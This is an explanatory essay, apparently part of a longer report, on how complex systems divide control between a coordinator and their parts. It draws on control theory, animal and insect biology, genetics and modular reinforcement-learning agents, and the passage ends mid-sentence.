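Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and if he stops to answer the phone, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100 + 10 + 1), and an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

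Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece. Tempus has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of finishing any watch he starts, or about 43 in a million. Hora has a chance of 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, of finishing each assembly. If p is the chance of an interruption, completing n steps in a row takes an average of

[(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1] / p

steps, counting the wasted ones. For Tempus this is about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 for each assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, so he is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated 4,000, because he charged Hora only five pieces per attempt, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten.

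Hora's advantage depends on how often the watchmakers are interrupted. If the chance of an interruption at each step is one in a thousand, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. At one in ten thousand, Tempus is about 5% faster, because Hora's method needs 1,110 steps even without interruptions. Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously as a model of evolution. He concluded only that complex systems evolve much faster if stable intermediate forms exist, and that this would explain why so many have parts within parts.

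Such systems are often *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the links inside each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms and thinly partitioned cubicles inside each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room reach a common temperature within hours, almost independently of the other rooms, but the rooms take days to even out with one another. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next, so a building with ten rooms of ten cubicles needs 10 readings instead of 100.

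Coordinating such a system is much easier because local controllers can handle the fast changes inside their own parts, and the coordinator needs only slow, summarised reports. An engineer can test whether a system is like this by measuring how strongly each part affects the others and how quickly the effects spread.

Controllers also have to be divided along the same lines as the system they control. The *Introduction to Complex Systems Science* gives the example of two pairs of friends who need to move two 200-pound couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds but can coordinate only with their own friend. Each pair can move a couch together, but if both pairs split up, neither couch moves because the two people lifting it can't coordinate.

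Not every system divides into nearly independent parts. Simon noted that consumer spending is strongly linked to most other sectors of an economy. He also suggested that systems without a hierarchical structure might exist but be too complicated for people to notice or understand, which would make near-decomposability look more common than it is.

### Why separate controllers are hard to plan for

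The limits so far favour leaving decisions to the parts, but dividing control also creates problems, even when all the parts share one goal. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams such as two robots that push a box together. Each robot sees only what its own sensors detect, and exchanging messages takes time away from pushing. The task is to find instructions that earn at least a given reward over a fixed number of steps.

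| Who acts, and on what information | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| One controller that sees the exact situation | P-complete |
| One controller with incomplete observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, each with its own incomplete observations | NEXP-complete |

A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. A computer can solve problems in P in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and problems in PSPACE with memory that grows the same way. A proposed solution to a problem in NEXP may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. Computer scientists suspect that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution, and they have proved that NEXP-complete problems have none. Bernstein and colleagues expect exact planning for separate agents to take doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

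The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents receives the coordinates of one square on a grid, without seeing the other's, and names a type of tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares, and one corner must have a particular tile. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, handing out both sets of coordinates one binary digit at a time takes only 40 steps. But to be sure of never losing a point, the agents need a plan that covers all 1,048,576 squares consistently. A single controller that saw both sets of coordinates would only have to find two tiles that suit those two squares.

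*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a single controller can condense everything it has observed into one estimate of the current situation. Separate agents generally have no such shared summary, because what each should do also depends on what the others have seen and will do.

In the model, one planner writes the instructions for all the agents before they start, and only the observing and acting are separate, so the result does not simply favor central control. It concerns how hard it is to write perfect instructions in the worst case, and rough ones may be easy to find. The difficulty also drops sharply when the agents have little effect on one another, as in a nearly decomposable system. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose combined observations reveal the exact situation. If no agent's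 actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, planning becomes NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. In one special case, with a single goal and uniform costs, it is P-complete.

A much smaller problem shows how separate information changes the kind of rule that works. Engineers had long known that one controller can best steer a linear system by responding in proportion to its best estimate, provided that random errors follow a bell curve and costs grow with the square of the error. This is called a *linear* rule. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published an example in which the best rule for two controllers with separate information is not linear, contrary to what had seemed natural to expect.

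In one version of his problem, two controllers that can't communicate try to bring a cart to a mark. The cart starts at a random distance to the left or right of the mark, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The first controller measures the position exactly, but moving the cart d metres incurs a penalty of 0.04 × d². The second can move the cart without penalty, but its position reading has an error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A final penalty equals the square of the remaining distance to the mark.

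A single controller with both sets of information would have zero cost, since it could remember the exact position and make only the move that adds no cost. For two controllers, the best pair of linear rules has an average cost of about 0.96, hardly better than if the first controller did nothing. If the first controller instead always moves the cart to 5 metres left or right of the mark, whichever is nearer, the second only has to distinguish two positions 10 metres apart, and it almost never confuses them when it takes its reading. The average cost then falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first move.

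The first controller's move therefore also works as a message. Nobody has proved which pair of rules is best, although the problem has only two decisions.

### When partial centralisation wins

Whether to centralise a decision depends largely on how hard it is to send information and how much the information changes on the way. For example, two delivery robots might each work in their own district, where one of two streets is always blocked. Every hour there is a 10% chance that the blockage moves to the other street. Each robot sees the blockage in its district directly, while a central dispatcher receives a report after some delay. A robot earns 10 points for taking the open street. The robots also share two chargers, and each earns 3 points if they use different ones. If both choose at random, they pick the same one half the time.

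A report that is d hours old is still correct with probability (1 + 0.8ᵈ)/2. The expected points for each robot are:

| Delay | Dispatcher decides everything | Robots decide everything | Dispatcher assigns chargers, robots choose streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| 10 hours | 8.5 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

With a delay of one hour, full central control beats full independence by half a point, but that lead disappears if sending reports lowers its score by more than half a point. With a delay of two hours, independence is better even if sending reports doesn't lower the score at all. Messages use resources in other systems too. Language-model agents working in a team, for example, have to process everything they send one another.

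Dividing the decisions works better than both, because the two choices need different information. The best street depends on a local fact that soon goes out of date. The best charger depends on what the other robot does, and an assignment made in the morning still works in the evening. Partial centralisation works best in cases like this, where the decisions that need coordination change slowly or need only a summary of local conditions. The robots could do without a dispatcher if a designer gave each its own charger in advance, though the designer would then have done the coordinating.

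The division works less well if the choices depend on each other. If the best charger depended on which street each robot took, the dispatcher would need fresh reports to assign chargers, and the robots would need to know each other's plans. Fast messages can make up for this. In 2005, Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall showed that a class of problems like Witsenhausen's becomes much easier if messages between controllers travel faster than the effects of their actions, although their result assumes perfect channels.

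Even where messages are fast and use few resources, a designer may still prefer to let the parts make some decisions. The *Introduction to Complex Systems Science* points out that a wrong decision at a high level affects more of the system and is harder to reverse. For example, a dispatcher that misjudges a street when routing a whole fleet of delivery robots delays every parcel, instead of the one parcel that a single robot would delay by making the same mistake.

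## How do animals, colonies and genomes keep their parts working together?

Natural selection shaped how work is divided between an octopus's brain and its arms, and between a queen bee and her workers. Biologists find out what each arrangement centralises by severing nerves, injecting drugs, marking individual bees with paint and crossbreeding flies. One part of the vertebrate brain seems to choose among competing actions for the whole animal. A honeybee swarm picks its new home, and the genes in a genome restrain one another, without a central selector.

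### A selector in the vertebrate brain

A rat that smells a cat during a meal can't feed and flee at once, because both actions need the same legs. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures deep in the brain, settle such conflicts. In this account, separate systems throughout the brain each prepare an action, such as feeding, drinking or escape. Each system connects directly to the circuits that move the muscles and also sends a signal to the basal ganglia.

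By default, the basal ganglia block all these lines. Their output cells fire continuously, which inhibits the circuits that produce movement. When one system's signal is strongest, other cells in the basal ganglia silence the output cells that block its line. That system's command then gets through, while the others stay blocked. Neuroscientists call this *disinhibition*. It is still a key element in models of how the basal ganglia select actions, according to *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* (2023).

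Comparing hunger with fear requires a common unit, which the delivery robot's sub-agents lacked. Redgrave and colleagues call this unit *salience*, or urgency. They suggested, only as a possibility, that the overall level of firing in a group of neurons represents salience while the pattern of firing specifies the action. Learning and inherited circuits shaped by natural selection determine how much salience each situation produces, whereas a robot's designer would have to choose these values. A faint sign of a predator, for example, has to outweigh a good meal. The basal ganglia arbitrate rather than aggregate, since the strongest signal wins outright and the fleeing rat is still hungry.

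A selector that always picks the most urgent action may switch back and forth between two actions. Suppose a rat's hunger stands at 50 and its thirst at 49. After a few bites its hunger falls to 48, so it walks to the water. After a few sips its thirst falls below its hunger, so it walks back to the food. If the action in progress gets a bonus of 10, the rat keeps eating until its hunger falls below 39. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that feedback provides such a bonus, because unblocking a system may also strengthen that system's signal.

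Several experiments fit their proposal. When researchers used a drug to silence output cells in the basal ganglia of rats, the animals seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could. Animals with very little dopamine, a chemical that regulates the basal ganglia, hardly move unless a stimulus is especially strong. Rats that have lost most of their forebrain still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant areas of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. The drugged rats could still coordinate their heads and mouths, so the details of the movement must come from somewhere else.

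The competing systems could also settle their conflicts without a central selector if each one inhibited all the others, so that the most active suppressed the rest. That would require n(n − 1) links for n competitors, whereas a central selector requires only 2n, one to and one from each competitor.

| Competitors | Links with mutual inhibition | Links with a selector | Extra links for one more competitor |
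|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 or 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 or 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 or 2 |

A central selector would save no links in an animal with three behaviours, but it would save thousands in one with a hundred. The saving is mainly in long connections, since the selector still has to compare its inputs. Redgrave and colleagues thought it compares them through mutual inhibition over short distances, although nobody had yet identified the exact wiring. They also expected much of the selection elsewhere in the brain to be distributed. In some invertebrate circuits, a small change in input switches the animal from one behaviour to another, and researchers can't find any component that does only the switching.

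### Octopus arms that move without the brain

An octopus's arms control much of their own movement. The nerve cords in the arms together contain four times as many neurons as the central brain (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024, *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*). A severed arm can still reach, probe, grip with its suckers and recoil from something harmful. These movements closely resemble those of an attached arm, according to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*.

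An octopus reaches for something by sending a bend along its arm. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* describes an experiment in which Sumbre and colleagues applied a short burst of electrical pulses to the exposed nerve cord of an amputated arm. The arm extended in the same way, although the pulses carried no instructions for individual muscles, so the programme for the movement must be in the arm. The brain may need to control only three or four quantities to direct a reach. Two set the direction of the arm's base, one drives the bend forward, and a fourth may control how far the arm lengthens. This leaves the brain with much less to control than if it directed every part of the arm, which can bend almost anywhere and has hundreds of suckers that move independently.

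The octopus brain seems to choose the general behaviour. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* reports that when researchers electrically stimulated the basal lobes, the brain's highest centres of movement control, several arms moved in the same way. The researchers could not move one particular arm alone, and stimulating different places could produce the same movement. These results suggest that the brain broadcasts a programme such as "reach" and that each arm works out the details from what it touches. Electrical stimulation is crude, though, and may activate many cells that the animal would normally use separately.

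In vertebrates, too, circuits in the spinal cord can produce the rhythm of walking, or pull a foot away from something sharp, with little or no help from the brain.

An octopus's arms are not fully independent. Olson and colleagues found that the arm's nerve cord is divided into segments, but nerves leaving between neighbouring segments follow different paths into the arm. Several adjoining segments must therefore work together to control its muscles. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (2026) notes that walking and feeding also require coordination between arms. An experiment on a single severed arm can't show how intact arms coordinate or how they would settle a conflict of purpose. They may have few such conflicts, because food that any arm catches goes to the same mouth.

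### How a honeybee swarm breaks a tie

In spring, several thousand worker bees may leave their hive with the queen and gather in a cluster nearby. Several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a cavity to live in. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance to indicate its location, dancing more intensely for a better site. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* points out that most bees visit no site and that most of the rest visit only one. The swarm still reliably agrees on the best site, so it can compare sites that few of its bees have compared.

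Scouts can also interrupt each other. A scout butts a dancer with her head and gives a short vibration, known as a *stop signal*. For *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011), Seeley and five colleagues recorded 40 dancers closely. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. In recordings of more dances, the signals came mostly towards the end, even when the dance was long. This suggests that they caused the dancing to stop and did not simply become more common as time passed.

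The team then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While each swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts with the other colour and only 24 from scouts with their own. Once scouts had begun to prepare the swarm for departure, dancers received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, roughly in line with the numbers of marked scouts. In two further swarms that had only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. The signals therefore seem to suppress dances for a rival site first and all dances later, which helps bring the scouts back before the swarm flies.

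Seeley and his colleagues used a mathematical model to work out why it matters whom the signals target. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed the model further. For two equally good sites, let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each and U the share not committed to either. If v is the value of each site and σ the strength of stop signalling, A changes at the rate

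dA/dt = vU + vAU − A/v − σAB.

The terms represent scouts that discover the site, scouts that dancers recruit, scouts that lose interest and scouts that stop signals from the other side return to the uncommitted pool. The equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives

d(A − B)/dt = (A − B)(vU − 1/v).

The stop signals cancel out of this equation because both groups lose scouts at the same rate. They still affect the result by enlarging the uncommitted pool. Dancers recruit from that pool in proportion to their numbers, so the larger group gains more recruits. Its lead grows if U is greater than 1/v² and otherwise shrinks to zero.

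Suppose v is 2. Without stop signals, the two groups settle at about 46% of the scouts each, leaving only 8% uncommitted. The lead would grow only if more than 25% were uncommitted, so the tie persists. It breaks once σ exceeds

4v³/(v² − 1)²,

which is about 3.6 when v is 2. A chance difference between the groups then grows until one site wins. If scouts instead gave stop signals to every dancer they met, the larger group would lose more scouts, and the tie would persist however strong the signalling was. In an earlier model, scouts persuaded each other to switch sites directly, and that also led to deadlock.

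A tie can be useful when both sites are poor. If both sites have a value v of 5, a stop-signalling strength σ of only about 0.9 is enough to break the tie. With σ fixed at 2, a swarm would choose quickly between two good sites but wait if both had a value of 2. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, two poor sites stayed level until scouts discovered a better third one, which then won. A swarm can't wait forever, because it lives on the honey it carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that gradually stronger stop signalling could force a choice before the honey runs out. But with stronger signalling, two sites must differ more in value before the swarm reliably picks the better one.

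No experiment in Seeley's study prevented bees from giving stop signals, so the claim that these signals break deadlocks rests on the model. The bees also disagree mainly because they have different information, not because they have different goals. A scout that dances for the losing site will still live in the winning one, and she benefits from a good choice just as the other bees do. The swarm therefore doesn't show that parts can reconcile opposed interests without a coordinator.

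### Genes that suppress other genes

Parts of a genome can conflict. A *selfish genetic element* increases its own share of the next generation at the expense of other genes in the same organism. For example, some genes on the X chromosome of flies kill sperm that carry a Y chromosome. A male with such a gene passes it to more of his offspring, but he makes fewer sperm and has mostly daughters. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, write that biologists once considered selfish elements oddities but now know they are widespread.

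The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that a "parliament of genes" keeps selfish genetic elements in check. A selfish element harms most of the other genes in the organism, so natural selection favours any that suppress it. These other genes also far outnumber the selfish ones. The parliament is a metaphor, since genes do not vote and nothing in the cell counts which side has the majority.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when suppression spreads. They considered selfish elements that gain by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. In their basic model, an organism with one copy of the distorting gene passes it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring instead of the usual half. The distortion also reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c. The gene spreads if

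c < t(1 − c).

Suppose a distorting gene reaches 60% of a carrier's offspring, so t is 0.2, and reduces the number of offspring by 10%, so c is 0.1. The gene spreads because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A suppressor also spreads if it reduces the number of offspring by less than c. If the reduction is 1%, carriers of the distorting gene have 99% of the normal number of offspring with the suppressor and 90% without it. The distorting gene then loses its advantage but still activates the suppressor, which reduces its carriers' offspring, so the gene dies out. If the suppressor is always active, the distorting gene can survive harmlessly.

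A selfish gene can persist if it does less harm than suppressing it would, but such a gene does little damage. Stronger variants usually reach more offspring and replace it, until the harm is large enough for a suppressor to spread. Scott and West conclude that selfish genes of this type tend to evolve towards their own suppression. The exception is a gene whose most successful variant still does less harm than suppressing it would.

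Suppressors take time to arise, so Scott and West also calculated how much distortion would remain on average. If θ is the fraction of genes that would benefit from a distortion of strength k, the average is approximately

kθr / (1 − θ),

where r is the rate at which a gene produces new distorters divided by the rate at which a gene produces new suppressors. When the two rates are equal and θ is 4%, the average is about 4% of full strength. Their estimate for the genes in a woman's cells that would benefit from more daughters is close to that figure. On the Y chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the genes that would benefit from more sons make up only about 0.1% of the genome. When θ reaches half, the formula gives distortion at full strength, and the details of how distorters interact also start to matter.

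Flies provide some support for the model. Natural populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also tend to have stronger suppression. In two species, experimental populations with a selfish X chromosome evolved suppressors. Crosses between species can reveal selfish genes that had no visible effect before, because some offspring inherit the selfish gene without its suppressor.

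Scott and West's model leaves out selfish elements that don't need to distort any trait of the organism. One of these is *Segregation Distorter*, which kills rival sperm that carry a particular DNA sequence. A fly population could resist it by losing that sequence or by evolving suppressors elsewhere in the genome. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of flies and found that the main defence was suppressors rather than loss of the sequence. Suppression therefore also occurs in at least one case that the model doesn't cover.

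Genomes don't always succeed in suppressing selfish genetic elements. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some have persisted at stable frequencies in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years. A gene that suppresses a selfish element may also be selfish. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a gene that protects spores from another gene's poison, but only if they inherit the protective gene. The poison kills the other spores, so the suppressor increases its own share of the next generation. The organism still benefits on average, although the suppressor doesn't spread by benefiting the whole genome equally.

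### Workers that remove each other's eggs

Conflicts over reproduction also occur inside insect colonies. In ants, bees and wasps, males hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. In many species, workers prevent this by destroying each other's eggs, a behaviour biologists call *worker policing*.

The traditional explanation is relatedness. Take any one gene in a worker. The chance that a male carries a copy of it is 1/2 if he is her own son and 1/4 if he is the queen's. If he is another worker's son, the chance depends on how many males the queen mated with. For n mates with equal numbers of offspring, it averages

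1/8 + 1/(4n).

A worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8 if the queen has one mate, 1/4 if she has two and 0.15 if she has ten. Each worker would pass on the most genes by having her own sons. But if the queen has more than two mates, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to those of other workers. Selection can then favour workers that destroy other workers' eggs, even though each worker would pass on more genes if her own eggs survived.

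If relatedness explains policing, workers should tolerate each other's sons when the queen has mated only once. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) argues that relatedness isn't the only reason for policing. Workers that lay eggs may do less for the colony, so stopping them can make the colony more productive and benefit the other workers.

Egg destruction isn't always evidence of policing. Workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* eat eggs laid by other workers, but are very unlikely to lay any while a fertile queen is present. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024) reports that, in established colonies without a queen, workers took about 60 days to lay their first eggs. Between 32% and 58% of queenless groups laid none within 160 days. The ants may simply destroy any egg that doesn't match the ones they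 know. This would prevent workers from reproducing in a colony with a queen, even if selection favoured the behaviour for another reason.

### Cancer as a failure of cooperation

The cells of an animal usually descend from one fertilised egg, so they share almost all their genes. Most of them will never produce offspring outside the body, but they help the few that can. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, describe six forms of cooperation on which complex bodies depend:

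- Cells divide only when the body needs them to.
- Damaged or surplus cells die.
- Cells share resources.
- They specialise in different tasks.
- They maintain the material and fluids around them.
- They stay close to the tissue they belong to.

Cancer involves the breakdown of these forms of cooperation. A mutant cell that ignores signals to stop dividing leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so natural selection inside the body favours it even though this harms the body. Healthy cells can't move away from it as free-living cells might, so bodies need ways to detect and remove such cells, including the immune system.

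Complex multicellular life evolved independently at least ten times, and biologists have found cancer or something like it in every lineage. *Cancer across the tree of life* (2015) reports that cells can fail to specialise properly in all forms of multicellular life. This suggests that the conflict comes from building a body out of cells that can reproduce, rather than from a weakness specific to animals.

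Maley and colleagues offer a way to organise what is known about cancer, but they did not test it in an experiment. Their 2015 list had five items, and they later added the sixth because the spread of tumours to other organs did not fit neatly under any of them. But they had used their approach to identify disrupted specialisation as a characteristic missing from the standard list of cancer's hallmarks, and the cancer researcher Douglas Hanahan later proposed a similar addition.

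Cancer cells can also start to cooperate. Groups of tumour cells sometimes break away and travel together, and these clusters are associated with a greater ability to start new tumours. Cooperation among parts can therefore harm the whole.

### What each system centralises

| System | What is central | What the parts do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate brain | Selection between competing actions | Signal urgency and guide the movement |
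| Octopus | Choice of general behaviour | Work out and carry out the movement |
| Honeybee swarm | Nothing in the choice of nest | Assess sites, recruit and stop rivals |
| Genome | Nothing | Suppress selfish genes |
| Insect colony | Most reproduction, in the queen | Destroy other workers' eggs |
| Animal body | No single judge of its cells | Respond to limits on growth, and detect and remove faulty cells |

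None of these systems has a component that combines the parts' purposes into one. The basal ganglia come closest to a coordinator, but they only select which system can use the muscles. Enforcement is also mostly distributed. Any worker in a colony can eat an egg laid by another worker, and a suppressor of a selfish gene can arise in any of thousands of other genes.

Genomes come closest to showing that a system can act coherently without a coordinator. Their genes have conflicting interests, and no single gene takes input from the others and settles their conflicts. But these conflicts are unusually easy to settle, because most genes leave the body in the same eggs and sperm, so nearly all of them benefit from the same outcome on any given trait. The majority that suppresses a selfish gene is therefore consistent, unlike the shifting majorities among the delivery robot's three sub-agents.

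### Can a designer copy these arrangements?

Some of the reasoning applies directly to machines. The count of links is arithmetic, so it holds for modules as well as for neurons, provided that the designer needs to economize on long connections. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (2015) turns the honeybee model's discovery, recruitment, loss of interest and stop signals into rules for artificial agents.

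Those rules work if the agents follow them honestly. An agent whose owner profits from one site could send stop signals constantly and never respond to any. Scout bees have little reason to do this because they will all share the new nest. Body cells and an octopus's arms also have aligned interests before any conflict starts, because the cells have nearly identical genes and the arms survive or die with the same animal.

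A robot's modules aren't genetically related, but a designer can give them a shared goal by rewarding each one only for the robot's overall result. Any remaining conflicts are about facts, but someone still has to decide how to weigh speed against battery use and crowds when scoring that result. Natural selection doesn't require anyone to choose these weights, because the number of surviving offspring already measures the whole animal's success.

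The policing cases are more useful when the parts' interests remain different, because they show what enforcement needs. The harm it prevents has to outweigh the burden it imposes, the enforcers have to gain from it, and most of the parts have to share an interest. Scott and West's formula predicts poor results as the share of parts that benefit from a distortion nears half. If three modules all have different interests, there may be no stable majority to enforce anything.

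Machines can also avoid one danger that bodies can't, because ordinary robot modules don't reproduce. Cancer develops because cells copy themselves with variations inside the body, so those that divide fastest become more common. But if a designer made extra copies of the modules that won control of the wheels most often and deleted the rest, modules that exaggerated their urgency would multiply, even if the parcels arrived later.

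## Do learning agents built from competing modules do better than agents with one objective?

Like a rat, a robot with competing behaviours needs a way to choose between them. Its designer can set the priorities by hand or let the robot learn them by trial and error. Designers of early robots of this kind set the priorities by hand.

### Brooks's layered robots

In the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and carrying out the plan. Brooks instead divided the controller by behaviour. The bottom layer keeps the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it explore. Each layer consists of simple modules that run at their own pace and exchange short messages. Engineers call this design the *subsumption architecture* because higher layers can take over the roles of lower ones. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer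 Architectures*, recalls that it set off a "firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots.

A designer can add the layers one at a time, so the robot can avoid obstacles before it can explore. Brooks's 1985 memo demonstrated the system in a detailed simulation, and the 1986 version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* reports that the system had controlled a real robot in a laboratory. Later in the decade, Jonathan Connell used similar principles to build Herbert, a robot that searched offices for empty soda cans.

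The approach was hard to extend to more complicated tasks. A higher layer works by replacing signals inside the lower layers, so its designer has to know how the lower layers work, and a change to the bottom layer can disrupt all the others. In the 1990s, many robot builders put a planner back on top of fast reactive behaviours, with a middle layer to choose which behaviours to run. Brooks's original design also didn't learn when one layer should override another, because the designer had fixed that in the wiring.

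### How an arbiter compares learned values

In *modular reinforcement learning*, each module learns from its own reward. For every action in every situation, it estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. This estimate is the action's *Q-value*. After each step, the module moves its old estimate towards

reward received + γ × Q-value of the next action,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An *arbiter*, which is a coordinator that only chooses between actions, then uses the modules' Q-values to pick one action for the whole agent.

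Suppose the delivery robot meets a pedestrian on a narrow path, and two of its modules have learned these values:

| Action | Speed module | Clearance module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow down | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Turn back | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An arbiter that adds the modules' values slows the robot down. An arbiter that picks the action with the highest single value keeps the robot going, because 10 is the highest number in either module's column. A third kind of arbiter learns which module to put in charge in each situation. It might choose either module here, but it would never slow the robot down, because slowing down isn't the highest-valued action for either module. Simpkins and Isbell, whose arbiter works this way, acknowledge this limitation.

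Adding the modules' values therefore finds compromises that the other methods miss, provided that the modules share a scale. *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (2018) points out that following the largest value ignores lower values that may matter, but that adding doesn't guarantee the highest long-run reward either. Some designs give the arbiter more information. For example, in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, Tajmajer trains a separate network for each objective and uses additional "decision values" to improve how the agent combines them. According to *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the choice of method can greatly affect performance, and no method is guaranteed to find the best behaviour.

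### When every module expects to be in charge

Adding can fail even if the modules share a scale. Suppose a robot stands between two parcels and can carry only one. One module gets 10 points for the left parcel and the other gets 10 for the right. The robot can also wait, and γ is 0.9. In *Q-learning*, a common method, a module updates its estimate using whichever next action has the highest value for that module, as if it would control the robot from then on. Each module therefore values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9:

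| Action | Left-parcel module | Right-parcel module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The arbiter chooses to wait, then faces the same choice at the next step, so the robot never picks up a parcel. Each module's values would be correct if it controlled the robot alone, but they can't both control it at the next step. Russell and Zimdars showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that modules that learn this way can make the whole agent perform worse than it could. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the name for this error, the "illusion of control", to their paper.

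Their remedy was *Sarsa*, in which every module updates its estimate using the action that the whole agent takes next. While the robot keeps waiting, the summed value of waiting shrinks by a tenth with each full update, from 18 to 16.2, then to 14.6, and to 9.6 after six updates, when picking up a parcel becomes the better choice. Once the robot's policy is to go left, waiting is worth 9 to one module and nothing to the other, so the sum stays below 10.

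Russell and Zimdars showed that an agent made of Sarsa modules reaches the best policy for the sum of the modules' rewards. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the same fix to neural networks and describes the resulting behaviour as equivalent to training on the summed reward. Modules trained this way therefore can't eventually do better than a single learner that has fully learned to maximise the same sum. Any advantage has to come from learning faster, using less memory or coping better with change.

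Showing each module only the part of the situation that affects its own reward saves memory, but it can undermine the repair. If the left-parcel module can't detect the right parcel, it can't tell why the robot sometimes goes right, so it can't predict what the robot will do next. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that modules with a partial view can't accurately estimate the whole agent's policy, and may therefore fail to settle on stable values. The paper's approach accepts some loss of performance in exchange for simpler learning problems.

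### Four needs and one body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared modular and monolithic agents. Each agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. The agent had an internal level for each resource, as an animal has for food and water. The levels started at 0.5, the target was 5, and every step used up 0.004 of each. Staying near one resource would replenish one level while the other three ran down. An agent could see only its own levels and the nine squares around it, and it had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

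The monolithic agent was one neural network with a reward that combined all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks with the same inputs, each rewarded for only one need, and an arbiter added their Q-values. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. Dulberg and colleagues first tuned the settings for the monolithic agent, including a discount factor of 0.5, and then used the same settings for the modular agent. If anything, this should have favoured the monolithic agent.

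Dulberg and colleagues first tested how much random exploration each agent needed. Learning agents usually begin with random actions to discover what works, and then take fewer of them. The researchers reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1% over a period that they varied from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods, but the modular agent did about equally well with any period. With a period of one step, the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents. The researchers suggest that conflict between modules makes the agent explore. When the food module brings the agent to food, for example, the water module learns about a place that it wouldn't have chosen to visit.

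In a second test, the random actions tapered off over 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged 50 runs of each agent. The modular agent brought its levels to the target and held them there sooner than the monolithic agent, which overshot. This result is the main evidence for their claim that modular agents learn from less experience.

Halfway through the same runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady. The monolithic agent's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

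The reward formula may explain part of that failure. The monolithic agent's reward was the reduction in

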